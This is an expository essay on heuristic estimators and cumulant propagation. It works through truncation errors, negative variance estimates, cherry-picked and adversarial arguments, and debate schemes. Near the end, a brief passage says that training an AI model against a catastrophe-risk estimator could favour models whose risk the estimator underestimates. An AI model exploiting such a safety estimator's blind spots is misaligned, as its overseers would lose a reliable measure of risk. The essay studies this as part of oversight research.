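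At order 3, the estimate rises to 7. The algorithm now tracks κ(x, x, x), but the rule for calculating it begins with the four-way cumulant κ(z, z, x, x), which order 3 leaves out. The algorithm therefore estimates κ(x, x, x) as 0 when it is really 8, and this difference is the entire remaining error. Because the algorithm calculates tracked cumulants from other estimates, tracking a cumulant can produce the same error as leaving it out.

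At order 4, the estimate is exact. The algorithm still drops cumulants of five and six variables, but the ones it would need in this circuit are 0. This case also confirms the misprint in the pseudocode. In the printed version, the last gate would add κ(y)κ(y) = 9 to the covariance of 12 instead of κ(y)κ(x) = 3, giving 21 instead of the correct 15.

Covariance propagation, described earlier, gives 7 for this circuit, although it tracks only means, variances and covariances, just like Algorithm 1 at order 2. The two methods differ in how they calculate the variance of a product. Covariance propagation treats the gate's two inputs as jointly normal, which gives the correct variance of 2 for z·z. Algorithm 1 instead sets a cumulant that includes the gate's own output to 0, which drops the terms Var(X)Var(Y) and Cov(X, Y)² from the formula for Var(XY). Wu and colleagues met a similar problem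 when they adapted the procedure to neural networks, where truncation causes much larger errors in cumulants that repeat a variable, so they calculate those cumulants separately.

The estimate can also depend on how the circuit is arranged. If the circuit first calculates z³ as x·z and then squares it, covariance propagation estimates the variance of z³ as 3 instead of 15, and returns 3 for the average of z⁶. The other circuit computes the same polynomial but gets an estimate of 7.

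### Arguments as lists of cumulants

Christiano and colleagues also describe a sparse version, in which the estimator tracks only the requested cumulants and treats all others as 0. An argument is then a list of groups of variables. We combine arguments by merging their lists, so repetition and order don't matter. The estimator calculates the cumulants' values itself with the gate rules, rather than taking them from the argument.

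The circuit for z⁶ has four variables, z, x, y and w, which form 69 different groups of up to four members if we allow repeats. An argument that lists only the nine groups in the table still gives the exact answer of 15.

But these nine depend on each other, so adding them one at a time can be misleading. Suppose we already track all the means and covariances, which gives an estimate of 1. Adding κ(x, x, x) leaves the estimate at 1, because the algorithm calculates this cumulant from κ(x, x, z, z), which it still treats as 0. Adding κ(x, x, z, z) next also leaves the estimate at 1, because that cumulant depends on κ(x, z, z). When we then add κ(x, z, z), the estimate jumps to 15. Someone who stopped after the first two additions would have wrongly concluded that the estimate had settled.

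### Cost, and when the answer is exact

Mean propagation takes one step per gate. Covariance propagation takes time proportional to the square of the number of gates, and its sparse version takes time proportional to the number of gates plus listed covariances. For higher orders, Christiano and colleagues say that Algorithm 1 can run in time roughly proportional to the square of the number of cumulants it tracks. That number rises quickly with the order. With 1,000 variables, there are about 500,000 pairs, 167 million groups of three and 42 billion groups of four, including groups that repeat a variable. When the important groups are very large, listing only those groups can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

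The algorithm would always be exact if it never truncated. Each use of the product rule replaces a gate by its two inputs, so the calculation eventually reaches cumulants of the circuit's own inputs, which are all known. With normal inputs, we can also calculate an order that is always high enough to make the estimate exact. Averages of products of normal variables come from matching the variables up in pairs, and a cumulant counts only the matchings that link all its members together. Linking r members takes at least r − 1 pairs, while a polynomial of degree d gives at most d/2 pairs. So any cumulant with more than d/2 + 1 members is 0, and dropping it causes no error. For z⁶ this gives order 4, as in the table.

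The order required can be very large even for a small circuit. Each squaring doubles the degree, so a circuit that squares its input 20 times in a row has a degree of about a million, and this rule requires order 524,289. As we add more pairs to the list in the sparse version of covariance propagation, its estimate approaches the output of full covariance propagation (7 for z⁶) rather than the exact value.

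Below the order that makes the answer exact, a higher order can be less accurate than a lower one. Take z⁶ − 15z², whose true average is 15 − 15 = 0. Mean propagation, which ignores correlations, gives the right answer, 0. Since the estimates are linear, the values in the table give 1 − 15 = −14 at order 2, 7 − 15 = −8 at order 3, and 0 again at order 4. Mean propagation is therefore a better choice here when there is enough compute for order 2 or 3 but not for order 4.

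The size of the latest change also doesn't indicate how much error remains. If we calculate z⁸ as y·y, the estimates at orders 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 25, 57 and 105, and only the last is exact. The successive changes are 1, 24, 32 and 48, so they keep growing even though the last one removes the error entirely.

### How well it works in practice

Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation was often much more reasonable than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They also say that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve their estimates but required more computation. They give no experimental results for either claim, so readers can't tell how large or consistent the improvements were. The same appendix says that it is easy to construct circuits where covariance propagation does worse than nothing. For z⁶ − 15z², for example, covariance propagation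 gives −8, and both it and the order-2 version of Algorithm 1 do worse than a blind guess of 0.

These statements are compatible if circuits like z⁶ − 15z² are rare among the ones people want to analyse. To check this, we would have to specify which circuits people want to analyse. Christiano and colleagues considered proving that the method is sound for circuits drawn from a particular random distribution, but set this aside because the result would be specific to that distribution and might not apply to any realistic circuit. Wu and colleagues later found in experiments on random neural networks that higher orders helped in wide networks but could make the estimates worse in narrow ones.

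### The size of what truncation drops

Cumulant propagation has nothing like the error bound for a Taylor series. The algorithm sets any cumulant it isn't tracking to 0, whether the true value is 0.001 or 1,000. It doesn't estimate the size of the missing value or record how much later gates will multiply the error, so the final number comes with no indication of how much truncation has changed it.

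The variances that the algorithm calculates can't reliably bound a covariance, because they are themselves estimates. The covariance of two variables can never exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the true variances would give a bound. But at order 2, the algorithm estimates the variance of x = z² as 0. This would imply that x has no covariance with any variable, when its covariance with y is 12.

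An error bound has to come from information about the particular circuit. Suppose a long chain of variables each has variance 1, and the covariance of two variables k places apart is 0.9ᵏ. The variance of their sum is then about 19 per variable. Tracking only neighbouring pairs gives about 2.8, but tracking pairs up to 50 places apart misses only about 0.09, or half a percent. Someone who can prove that the covariances fall at this rate can calculate the error in advance and choose how many pairs to track, so the approximation is controlled in this case. Christiano and colleagues say a sparse list can work extremely well in a similar case, where covariances shrink exponentially with distance. However, the algorithm would run the same way if the distant covariances didn't shrink.

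Replacing unknown cumulants by 0 can even contradict the cumulants that the algorithm tracks. According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation meets all six of their conditions for a heuristic estimator except respect for proofs. It is easy to prove that the average of a square can't be negative, but the algorithm often gives a negative estimate for one.

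## Estimates that fall outside the possible range

Cumulant propagation can give impossible estimates. At order 3, it estimates the averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ as 1, 3 and 7. Its estimates are linear, so it estimates the average of z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z² as 7 − 18 + 9 = −2. But this polynomial is the square of z³ − 3z, so its average can't be negative, and is in fact 6.

Christiano and colleagues show how truncation causes this in an example with only three variables.

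### A missing covariance

Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9. Suppose that nobody has calculated Cov(X, Z), and we want the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z)

Sparse covariance propagation sets the missing covariance to 0 and returns −1.2.

The two known covariances rule this out. We can write X as 0.9Y + U and Z as 0.9Y + V, where U and V are the parts of X and Z that Y doesn't account for. Each is uncorrelated with Y and has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Then Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 + Cov(U, V), and Cov(U, V) must lie between −0.19 and 0.19, because the magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So Cov(X, Z) is between 0.62 and 1, and the average we want is between 0.04 and 0.8. This certified bound comes from the same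 data the estimator used to get −1.2.

If we know nothing about how U and V are related, we can presume that they are independent. This gives Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 and an estimate of 0.42, the midpoint of the interval. It is also the maximum entropy guess given the known variances and covariances. Both 0 and 0.81 come from presuming independence, but we get 0 by treating X and Z as unrelated even though both are closely tied to Y, and 0.81 by treating only the leftover parts as unrelated. In a 2012 post, Tao recommends the second approach, which he calls the "advanced heuristic". If two events are obviously correlated, we presume that they are independent once we have accounted for the cause of the correlation.

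The same gap can produce an impossible probability. Suppose three bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first two agree 95 percent of the time, and so do the last two. If we write the bits as a, b and c with values +1 and −1, each has variance 1 and each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, as before. The probability of the pattern 1, 0, 1 is E[(1 + a)(1 − b)(1 + c)]/8. If we set the missing covariance, between a and c, and the three-way cumulant to 0, the estimate is (1 − 0.9 − 0.9)/8 = −0.1. The true probability is at most 0.025, because the first two bits are 1, 0 only 2.5 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues report that cumulant propagation also gives boolean circuits probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, and they believe this failure is closely connected to the negative estimates for squares.

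Longer chains make the problem worse. For five variables with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 between neighbours, setting the other covariances to 0 gives an estimate of −2.2 for the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, because the variances contribute 5 and the four neighbouring pairs subtract 7.2. With 100 variables, the same method gives −78.2. The maximum entropy guess for the covariance of two variables k places apart is 0.9ᵏ, which gives estimates of about 1.06 for five variables and 5.8 for 100.

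### When no distribution fits

We could avoid these negative variances by calculating the covariance of every pair, but the same problem returns with higher cumulants. Christiano and colleagues consider a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. An estimator that works at order 5 tracks all of these and sets the sixth cumulant to 0. The partition formula then gives E[X⁴] = 3 + 100 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 15 + 15 × 100 = 1515, so

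E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1515 = −9085

The paper takes E[X⁴] to be 100 and prints −8485, but the conclusion is the same.

Here too, the tracked values limit the missing one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[X²]E[X⁶] is at least E[X⁴]², so E[X⁶] is at least 103² = 10,609 and the sixth cumulant is at least 9,094. It equals 9,094 if X is 0 except for a 1 in 103 chance of being √103 or −√103, with both signs equally likely. It has no upper limit. A fourth cumulant of 100 means X occasionally takes very large values, which also make the sixth cumulant large, so 0 is not a neutral guess for it.

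Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that a distribution with only finitely many non-zero cumulants must be normal (or constant), so all its cumulants above the second order are 0. Any estimator that has a non-zero cumulant of order 3 or higher and sets everything beyond some order to 0 therefore produces a list of cumulants that no distribution has. For example, if the variance and the fourth cumulant of X were its only non-zero cumulants, the average of cos(X) would be e raised to the power −1/2 + 100/24, or about 39, which is impossible because a cosine is never greater than 1.

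A list of cumulants that no distribution could have can still give a correct estimate, because each estimate uses only some of the cumulants. At order 4, cumulant propagation gives z² the cumulants 1, 2 and 8, followed by zeros. No distribution has these cumulants, and the true cumulants of z² are all positive. The estimate for the average of z⁶ is exactly right because it depends only on the first three cumulants, which are correct.

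Maximum entropy can't supply the missing sixth cumulant of X, because no distribution with the five known cumulants has the highest entropy. Among distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, but its fourth cumulant is 0. Suppose we make X normal except for a one in a million chance of a value near 100 or −100. This adds 10⁻⁶ × 100⁴ = 100 to the fourth moment but only 0.01 to the variance, which we can offset by making the normal part slightly narrower. The entropy barely changes, and the sixth moment is about a million. If we make the exception rarer and its values larger, the entropy gets as close as we like to that of the normal distribution without reaching it, and the sixth moment grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues don't think this approach can be the basis of a reasonable algorithm.

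### Repairing the estimates

The simplest repair is to replace a negative estimate with 0 whenever an argument shows that the quantity is a sum of squares. This never increases the error, since the true value is at least 0. But Christiano and colleagues find it highly unsatisfying, because it discards everything that went into the estimate and returns a value at the edge of the possible range. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is at least 0.04, so in that case even 0 is impossible.

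They make a related objection for networks with two linear layers. If each layer has 1,000 values, the variance of one output is a sum of a billion terms, and a sparse method adds up perhaps a few million of them. If their sum is negative, an estimate of 0 assumes that the remaining terms exactly cancel it, which we have no reason to expect.

Replacing negative estimates by 0 can also violate linearity. The separate estimates for X², XY and the other products still add up to −1.2, not 0. Raising Cov(X, Z) from 0 to 0.6 restores agreement, but then the estimate for (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is −0.04. Cov(X, Z) must reach 0.62 before all such squares have estimates of at least 0.

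We could instead ignore the covariances that cause the problem. Let A, B, C and D have mean 0, with Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1. If all other cumulants are 0, the average of ABCD is 1, but an estimator that ignores the covariances returns 0. Christiano and colleagues reject this approach because the covariances are strong evidence about the product, and an estimator that ignores them might have to ignore nearly everything.

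When the known covariances form a chain or a tree, maximum entropy is fast and never gives a negative variance. For the chain above, we add the variables one at a time and keep only the variance of the running total and its covariance with the latest variable. Multiplying that covariance by 0.9 gives the covariance with the next variable, so one pass is enough. For other patterns of pairs, Christiano and colleagues say that a repair takes time proportional to the square of the number of variables, which removes the advantage of tracking only a few pairs. For higher moments, they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Even if we know the joint distribution of every five out of six variables, they don't know how to approximate the maximum entropy guess for all six in polynomial time.

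### Later work on respecting proofs

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center turned the covariance problem into a public challenge. Its *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered prizes for fast solutions to two problems about partly known matrices, and described them as closely related to one of the simplest cases where the center had found no reasonable linear-time estimator. Solutions could allow variances as low as −ε, for a small tolerance ε. Nobody solved either problem completely, and the center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500 each.

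ARC wanted the running time to depend on the logarithm of 1/ε, so that making ε ten times smaller would add only a fixed amount of time. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presents solutions whose running time grows as a power of 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the running time.

ARC had also weakened its requirements by the time it closed the contest. It had hoped for an estimator that would give every weighted sum of the variables a non-negative variance, whatever the arguments, but it now expected this to be computationally difficult. The announcement also reports, without giving the proof, a theorem of Eric Neyman's about quantities f(x) that depend on an input x. Suppose a single argument proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Unless P = PP, no fast estimator can meet ARC's other conditions and also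 use this argument to ensure that its estimate of f(x) is never negative. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and few computer scientists expect a fast method for all of them.

ARC's weaker requirement is that the estimate for a particular x be non-negative if someone supplies a proof that the true value is non-negative. In the three-variable example, an estimator could raise Cov(X, Z) to 0.6 when someone points out that (X − 2Y + Z)² is a square, and to 0.62 when someone does the same for (X − 1.8Y + Z)². Every square that comes with a proof then gets a non-negative estimate, but some other square may still have a negative one.

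For boolean circuits, an algorithm in Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. According to Christiano and colleagues (2024), it lists the linear constraints that the two conditions place on its estimates and finds a solution by linear programming. But adding an uninformative argument can change its estimates, which violates the condition on irrelevant arguments. The constraints alone also don't determine a single estimate. In the example with three bits, they allow any probability from 0 to 0.025 for the pattern 1, 0, 1.

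Sums of squares don't cover every case either. The polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which Theodore Motzkin published in 1967, is never negative but isn't a sum of squares of polynomials. An estimator could respect every sum-of-squares proof and still estimate that this polynomial has a negative average. Christiano and colleagues still consider sums of squares a powerful and flexible proof system, and think an estimator that respected such proofs would be a major step forward.

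### The permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix

The permanent is the hardest of their examples to repair. It adds up one product of matrix entries for each permutation of the columns. A matrix is positive semidefinite if its entries are the dot products of some list of vectors, as with every covariance matrix. The permanent of such a matrix is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. But if an estimator calculates only some of the products and counts the rest as 0, its estimate may be negative.

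Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, give a small example. Their matrix of inner products has 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. One of its six products is 1, three are 1/4 and two are −1/8, so the permanent is 1.5. An argument that lists only the two negative products gives an estimate of −1/4. If we replace this estimate with 0, we assume that the other four products add up to 1/4, but they add up to 1.75. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, so a short list usually gives little information about the total unless the matrix is very sparse or structured.

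Christiano and colleagues found a better estimator for lists of permutations that commute, meaning that applying them in either order has the same effect. The two negative products in the example come from such permutations. For such lists, the researchers can construct random variables so that each product is the correlation between two of them, then apply maximum entropy. They don't know how to extend this to other lists.

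Cumulant propagation has a closely related problem. If X₁, …, Xₙ are jointly normal with mean 0, the average of (X₁X₂…Xₙ)² is the same sum as the permanent of their covariance matrix, except that each product is multiplied by 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of cycles in its permutation. (The paper gives the factor as 2ᶜ, which would double the variance when n = 1.) With the matrix above, the true average is again 1.5, and the two negative products together contribute −1.

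Other algorithms estimate these permanents with a proven limit on the error. *Simply Exponential Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2017) gives a method that looks for a matrix D whose permanent is easy to calculate and for which D minus the original matrix is positive semidefinite. The permanent of D is then an upper bound. In the example, D can have 1.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the bound is 1.5³ = 3.375. For an n × n matrix, the method is accurate to within a factor of about 4.84ⁿ.

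Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices*, proved that approximating the permanent of an n × n positive semidefinite matrix to within a factor of cⁿ is NP-hard for any constant c below about 1.78, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *Optimal e^((γ+o(1))n)-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) gives an algorithm that matches this limit apart from lower-order terms. For a 20 × 20 matrix, 1.78ⁿ is about 100,000. These algorithms therefore return possible values, but their certified error bounds are very wide. They also take only the matrix as input, so calculating more of the products doesn't refine their estimates, whereas it would refine a heuristic estimator's.

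### How much a possible value is worth

Knowing that an estimate is possible is more useful when the possible range is narrow. For (X − 2Y + Z)², the maximum entropy guess of 0.42 can be wrong by at most 0.38. The sixth cumulant of the variable with a fourth cumulant of 100 must be at least 9,094 but has no upper limit, so an estimate within the possible range could still be wrong by any amount.

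An estimated probability between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, but that limit is of little use for rare events. In ARC's example of three catastrophic conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ and the alternative of 10⁻⁶ are both within the possible range. Checking for negative variances can also miss large errors. As we saw earlier, if we add up the variables in a long chain without alternating their signs, tracking only neighbouring pairs makes the estimated variance far too small, but it stays positive.

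An estimate outside the possible range can be more accurate than one inside it. In the example with three bits, the estimate of −0.1 is wrong by at most 0.125, whereas a blind guess of 1/2 is wrong by at least 0.475.

A negative estimate for a square also shows that something is missing. If the estimate is −1.2, the error must be at least 1.2, and it makes sense to look for an omitted correlation, such as Cov(X, Z). An estimator that replaces −1.2 with 0 without reporting the change hides this evidence, although its error could still be as large as 0.8.

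## Why more arguments need not bring an estimate closer to the truth

An estimator could get worse as people gave it more arguments, even if it never returned an impossible value. Christiano and colleagues use the term "monotonic improvement" for the condition that a further argument never moves the estimate away from the true value. They consider this condition desirable but deliberately left it off their list of six, and they don't expect any estimator to satisfy it.

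### Three unknown signs

Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our estimate for their sum is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, which raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

The proof is valid, and 1 is the best guess for anyone who knows only A, so even an ideal reasoner would make this mistake. It can happen even if nobody chose A to mislead. If the signs are like fair coin tosses, a proof of A's value makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time. A second proof, of B's value, makes it worse half the time, because the estimate based on A alone is exactly right whenever B and C cancel.

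On average, though, the squared error falls. The error starts as the whole sum, whose mean square is 3 because each sign contributes 1 and the cross terms average to 0. Each proof removes one sign from the error, so the mean squared error falls from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. For a sum of 100 signs, it falls by 1 with each proof, from 100 to 0, even though the first proof is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. Every increase or reduction has size 1, but the reductions start from larger errors and so change the squared error more.

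This average covers all the ways the signs could have turned out. For one particular sum, even randomly chosen proofs can make the estimate worse. If 50 of the 100 signs are +1 and 50 are −1, the initial guess of 0 is exactly right, and any first proof makes the estimate wrong. After 50 randomly chosen proofs, the typical error is about 5.

Researchers' claims about cumulant propagation also concern averages or typical cases. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the estimate's accuracy only in expectation over a network's random weights, and only as the network becomes very wide. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC says that including more cumulants gives a more accurate estimate for most values of the weights. Neither claim rules out that adding the next cumulant could make the estimate worse for a particular network.

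### Choosing which terms to reveal

Someone who can see all the terms of a sum in advance can make an estimate of it worse on purpose. Christiano and colleagues give a series of increasingly severe examples in an appendix on cherry-picking. Each uses a sum whose terms average 0 given the information available to the estimator. An argument calculates one term, and the estimator still uses 0 for all the others.

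Suppose that 55 of 100 signs are +1 and 45 are −1, so that the sum is 10. Proving only the 45 negative values moves the estimate from 0 to −45 and increases the error from 10 to 55. All 45 proofs are correct, and each one makes the estimate worse. Even after 45 negative values in a row, the estimate for each remaining term is still 0, because none of the proofs connects one term with another.

A finite sum at least runs out of terms. The next example is the infinite sum

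X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 and s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the mean square of X is 1 + 1/2²ˢ + 1/3²ˢ + …. This is finite because 2s is greater than 1, so X itself is finite with probability 1. But the positive terms alone add up to about half of 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is infinite because s is less than 1. An arguer who reveals only positive terms can push the estimate above any number, and one who reveals only negative terms can push it below any number. This remains possible however many terms the estimator has already seen.

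A few hundred arguments can be enough to make an estimate much worse. With s = 2/3, X has a standard deviation of about 1.9. About 210 of the first 420 terms are positive, and revealing only those brings the estimate to about 10, more than five standard deviations from 0.

The total of an ordinary series can also depend on the order of its terms. In the usual order, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, the total is about 1.04, although each term still appears once. Bernhard Riemann proved in the 19th century that if a series converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel, we can rearrange it to give any total. Rearranging doesn't change the total of an absolutely convergent series, which is one that still converges when we make every term positive.

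Someone who cherry-picks arguments has more freedom than someone who rearranges a series, as in Riemann's theorem, because a rearrangement must eventually include every term and a cherry-picker can leave arguments out. The rule that reordering arguments makes no difference doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because it applies to a fixed set of arguments and the arguer controls which set the estimator has at any moment.

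Finite sums have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a sum has m terms of equal size and a standard deviation of ε, so that each term is ε/√m or −ε/√m. About half the terms are positive, and they add up to (m/2) × (ε/√m) = ε√m/2. Christiano and colleagues give the possible error as ε√m, leaving out the constant factor. With a million terms and a standard deviation of 1, revealing all the positive terms and none of the negative ones gives an estimate of about 500. Without any arguments, a guess of 0 would usually be wrong by about 1. The estimate doesn't become reliable until someone has calculated a large fraction of the terms.

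### A debate between two arguers

An obvious remedy is to have two opponents take turns making arguments of equal length, one trying to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. This works when every f(x) is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The kth positive term and the kth negative term both tend to come near position 2k in the series, so they roughly cancel.

Now suppose that each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its average is still 0, and the sum is still finite with probability 1. But the kth term with a value of 2 now comes near position 3k, and the kth term with a value of −1 comes near position 3k/2. If each arguer always reveals the largest remaining term in their favour, the estimate after n turns each is about

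2 × (1/3ˢ + 1/6ˢ + … + 1/(3n)ˢ) − (1/1.5ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/(1.5n)ˢ)

= (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × (1 + 1/2ˢ + … + 1/nˢ)

The first factor is positive because s is less than 1, and the second grows without limit, so the estimate tends to infinity. With s = 2/3, the estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 turns each and 59 after a million, although the true sum has a standard deviation of 2.7.

The side arguing for a high value wins because it can reveal a 2 on every turn, while its opponent can only reveal a −1. If the opponent had two turns for every one of the other side's, both would work through the series at the same rate and the 2s and −1s would cancel. But a judge would have to know that this was the right ratio, and could work it out from the positions of the revealed terms only by assuming that both sides take the largest terms first.

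### A quantity with proven limits

In these examples, the estimate can grow infinitely large because nobody can prove a bound on the sum. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a quantity X that provably lies between −1 and 1. They take the series with s = 2/3 and signs of +1 or −1, and cap its running total so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. X is the highest level that the capped total keeps returning to. If the series converges, X is its capped sum.

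Suppose an arguer reveals negative terms until they add up to less than −100. X can then be above −1 only if the remaining terms at some point add up to more than 99. The estimator treats those terms as independent, with a total variance of no more than 3.6, so it gives this a probability below 1 percent and estimates X to be very close to −1. The arguer can then reveal positive terms until the revealed total exceeds 100, which moves the estimate close to 1. Because the terms never run out, the arguer can keep moving the estimate between values near −1 and near 1 forever, whatever the true value of X.

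A total of 10 would be enough, so 100 leaves a wide margin. With a total of 10, the remaining terms would have to add up to more than 9, which is nearly five standard deviations. About 210 negative terms would bring the estimate close to −1, about 1,400 positive terms would then bring it close to 1, and about 4,300 more negative terms would return it close to −1.

The proven limits still guarantee that the error is never more than 2. But they don't narrow as arguments accumulate, and an arguer can move the estimate across the full range they allow. Christiano and colleagues can also combine this example with the uneven debate to construct a debate that oscillates forever.

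### How much selection does the damage need?

Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Even then, each new argument need not improve the estimate, since the estimate of A + B + C can get worse without any cherry-picking. Avoiding cherry-picking is a better defence against large and systematic errors. We can test that defence on a sum of a million terms, each 0.001 or −0.001, where the sum has a standard deviation of 1.

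| Rule for revealing terms | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Reveal a random half | 0 |
| Follow a fixed order, but stop where the estimate is highest | 0.8 |
| Draw 1,000 random halves and reveal the one with the highest estimate | 1.6 |
| Draw a million random halves and reveal the one with the highest estimate | 2.4 |
| Reveal every positive term | 500 |

Limited selection causes only a small error here, because even the best of a million random halves contains almost as many negative terms as positive ones. An error in the hundreds requires someone to choose the terms one by one after seeing their values.

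But this kind of selection can happen without any intention to mislead. ARC discusses the average of the Liouville function over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). The function is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 otherwise. ARC's estimator starts at 0 and adds the function's value divided by 2³⁰ for each number checked. The numbers could be a random selection or those from 1 to m.

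Suppose someone checks the primes first because tables of primes are easy to find. Every prime has exactly one prime factor, so the function is −1 at each of them. Checking all of the roughly 54 million primes below 2³⁰ moves the estimate to about −0.05. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is almost certainly within 0.0001 of 0, so this seemingly harmless choice of what to check first has made the error hundreds of times larger. The heuristic arguments that people notice first may also be biased in one direction.

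One way to keep people from picking arguments that favor the answer they want is to fix the argument before anyone asks the question. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, a current ARC researcher says that ARC no longer plans to pick arguments for specific questions. It hopes instead to learn a single argument while a neural network is being trained, and to use that argument for typical questions about the network. The argument would have roughly as many parameters as the network. A randomly chosen quantity should need no argument.

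They might still pick the question. According to the comment, a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. For example, in the sum of a million terms, somebody could list exactly the 500,000 positive terms and ask what they add up to. Without advice the estimate is 0, while the true answer is 500.

### Which quantities are badly behaved?

Christiano and colleagues also say these problems currently seem confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. They suggest that some analogue of absolute convergence might guarantee that estimates settle, but they don't know how to define it. They find it disappointing that a proven bound isn't enough.

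The paper's goal is to find, for each convincing informal argument, a formal version that keeps the estimate close to the same value whatever other arguments people add, including deliberately misleading ones. According to the paper, this goal would be impossible if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, and the whole project would then be in question.

For infinite sums, absolute convergence is exactly the condition we need to bound how far further terms can move the estimate. If s is 2 instead of 2/3, the terms after the first hundred add up to less than 0.01, even if they all have the same sign. Once the estimator has the first hundred terms, no choice of further terms can move the estimate by more than that. We can calculate this certified bound without knowing any of the remaining signs.

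Absolute convergence is too weak a test on its own, because every finite sum converges absolutely, including the one that a cherry-picker can move by 500. A more useful test is to add up the sizes of the terms, ignoring their signs, and compare the total with the standard deviation. For the million equal terms, the total is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 1, so an arguer has a lot of room to mislead. For terms of size 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the total is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.15, however many terms there are.

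Christiano and colleagues expect the estimate to be stable for some quantities, including the number of twin primes below a large N. There are 8,169 pairs below a million, and the Hardy–Littlewood formula predicts about 8,248. Suppose an arguer lists all 8,169 pairs and no other numbers. An estimator that corrects only the cases it is shown counts these pairs as certain and adds nearly 8,200 expected pairs from the remaining numbers, for a total of about 16,300. This estimator therefore fails to meet the goal if it has to handle lists of any length.

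Limiting the length of the list solves this problem. Each listed pair changes the estimated count by at most 1, so 80 pairs can change it by no more than 1 percent. Below 2²⁵⁶, the range Christiano and colleagues use as an example, the expected number of pairs is so large that no list anyone could write would noticeably change the estimate. The same is true of SHA-256, where showing that one input doesn't give an output of all zeros changes the estimated probability by only about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

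These limits apply to arguments that settle one case at a time. Many heuristic arguments, such as the observation that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, affect all the cases at once. We can't add up the sizes of such arguments in advance, because we can't list the ones nobody has noticed yet. An analogue of absolute convergence would have to cover these arguments too.

### Taking the selection into account

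According to Christiano and colleagues, a robust estimate requires reasonable beliefs about both the arguments' content and how someone selected them. If an arguer chose an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, we also learn that they found no argument that would raise it more. A heuristic estimator that makes no assumptions about selection can't use this information.

An estimate can be far off if it ignores how an arguer chose what to reveal. Suppose an arguer knows the three signs A, B and C, wants a high estimate of their sum and may reveal only one sign. The arguer reveals a +1 if there is one, choosing at random if there are several. When we see A = 1, the ordinary estimate for the sum is 1. But this arguer would have revealed a +1 in seven of the eight possible cases, and the average sum over those seven is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the arguer reveals a −1, the ordinary estimate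 is −1, but we can infer that all three signs are −1 and the sum is −3.

Even the most misleading evidence can give an exact answer if we know the rule for selecting it. If we see about 500,000 positive terms from the sum of a million and don't know how someone picked them, we will overestimate the sum by about 500. If we know that they are all the positive terms, then every other term must be −0.001, and we can calculate the sum exactly.

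A user therefore needs to know whether the arguer saw the values before choosing what to reveal, how many alternatives the arguer had, and whether the arguer could stop when the estimate looked right. Choosing terms at random, with the number fixed in advance, removes all of these opportunities for selection. Full cumulant propagation also leaves little room for selection, but with the sparse version the user needs to know where the list of groups came from. Even a fixed rule does not guarantee balance, as the example of the primes showed.

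Selection can also act on the thing being estimated. ARC hopes eventually to train an AI model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Such training could favour models whose risk the estimator underestimates, even if nobody cherry-picked the arguments. ARC's plan therefore calls for an estimator that is "adversarially robust".

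## Surprise accounting as a measure of what is left unexplained

Past corrections are a poor guide to how much error remains in an estimate. Christiano and colleagues suggested also looking at how surprising the fact being explained still is, given the arguments found so far. If it still looks like an enormous coincidence, we have probably missed something, but there may be little left to find once hardly any coincidence remains.

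### Charging for the explanation

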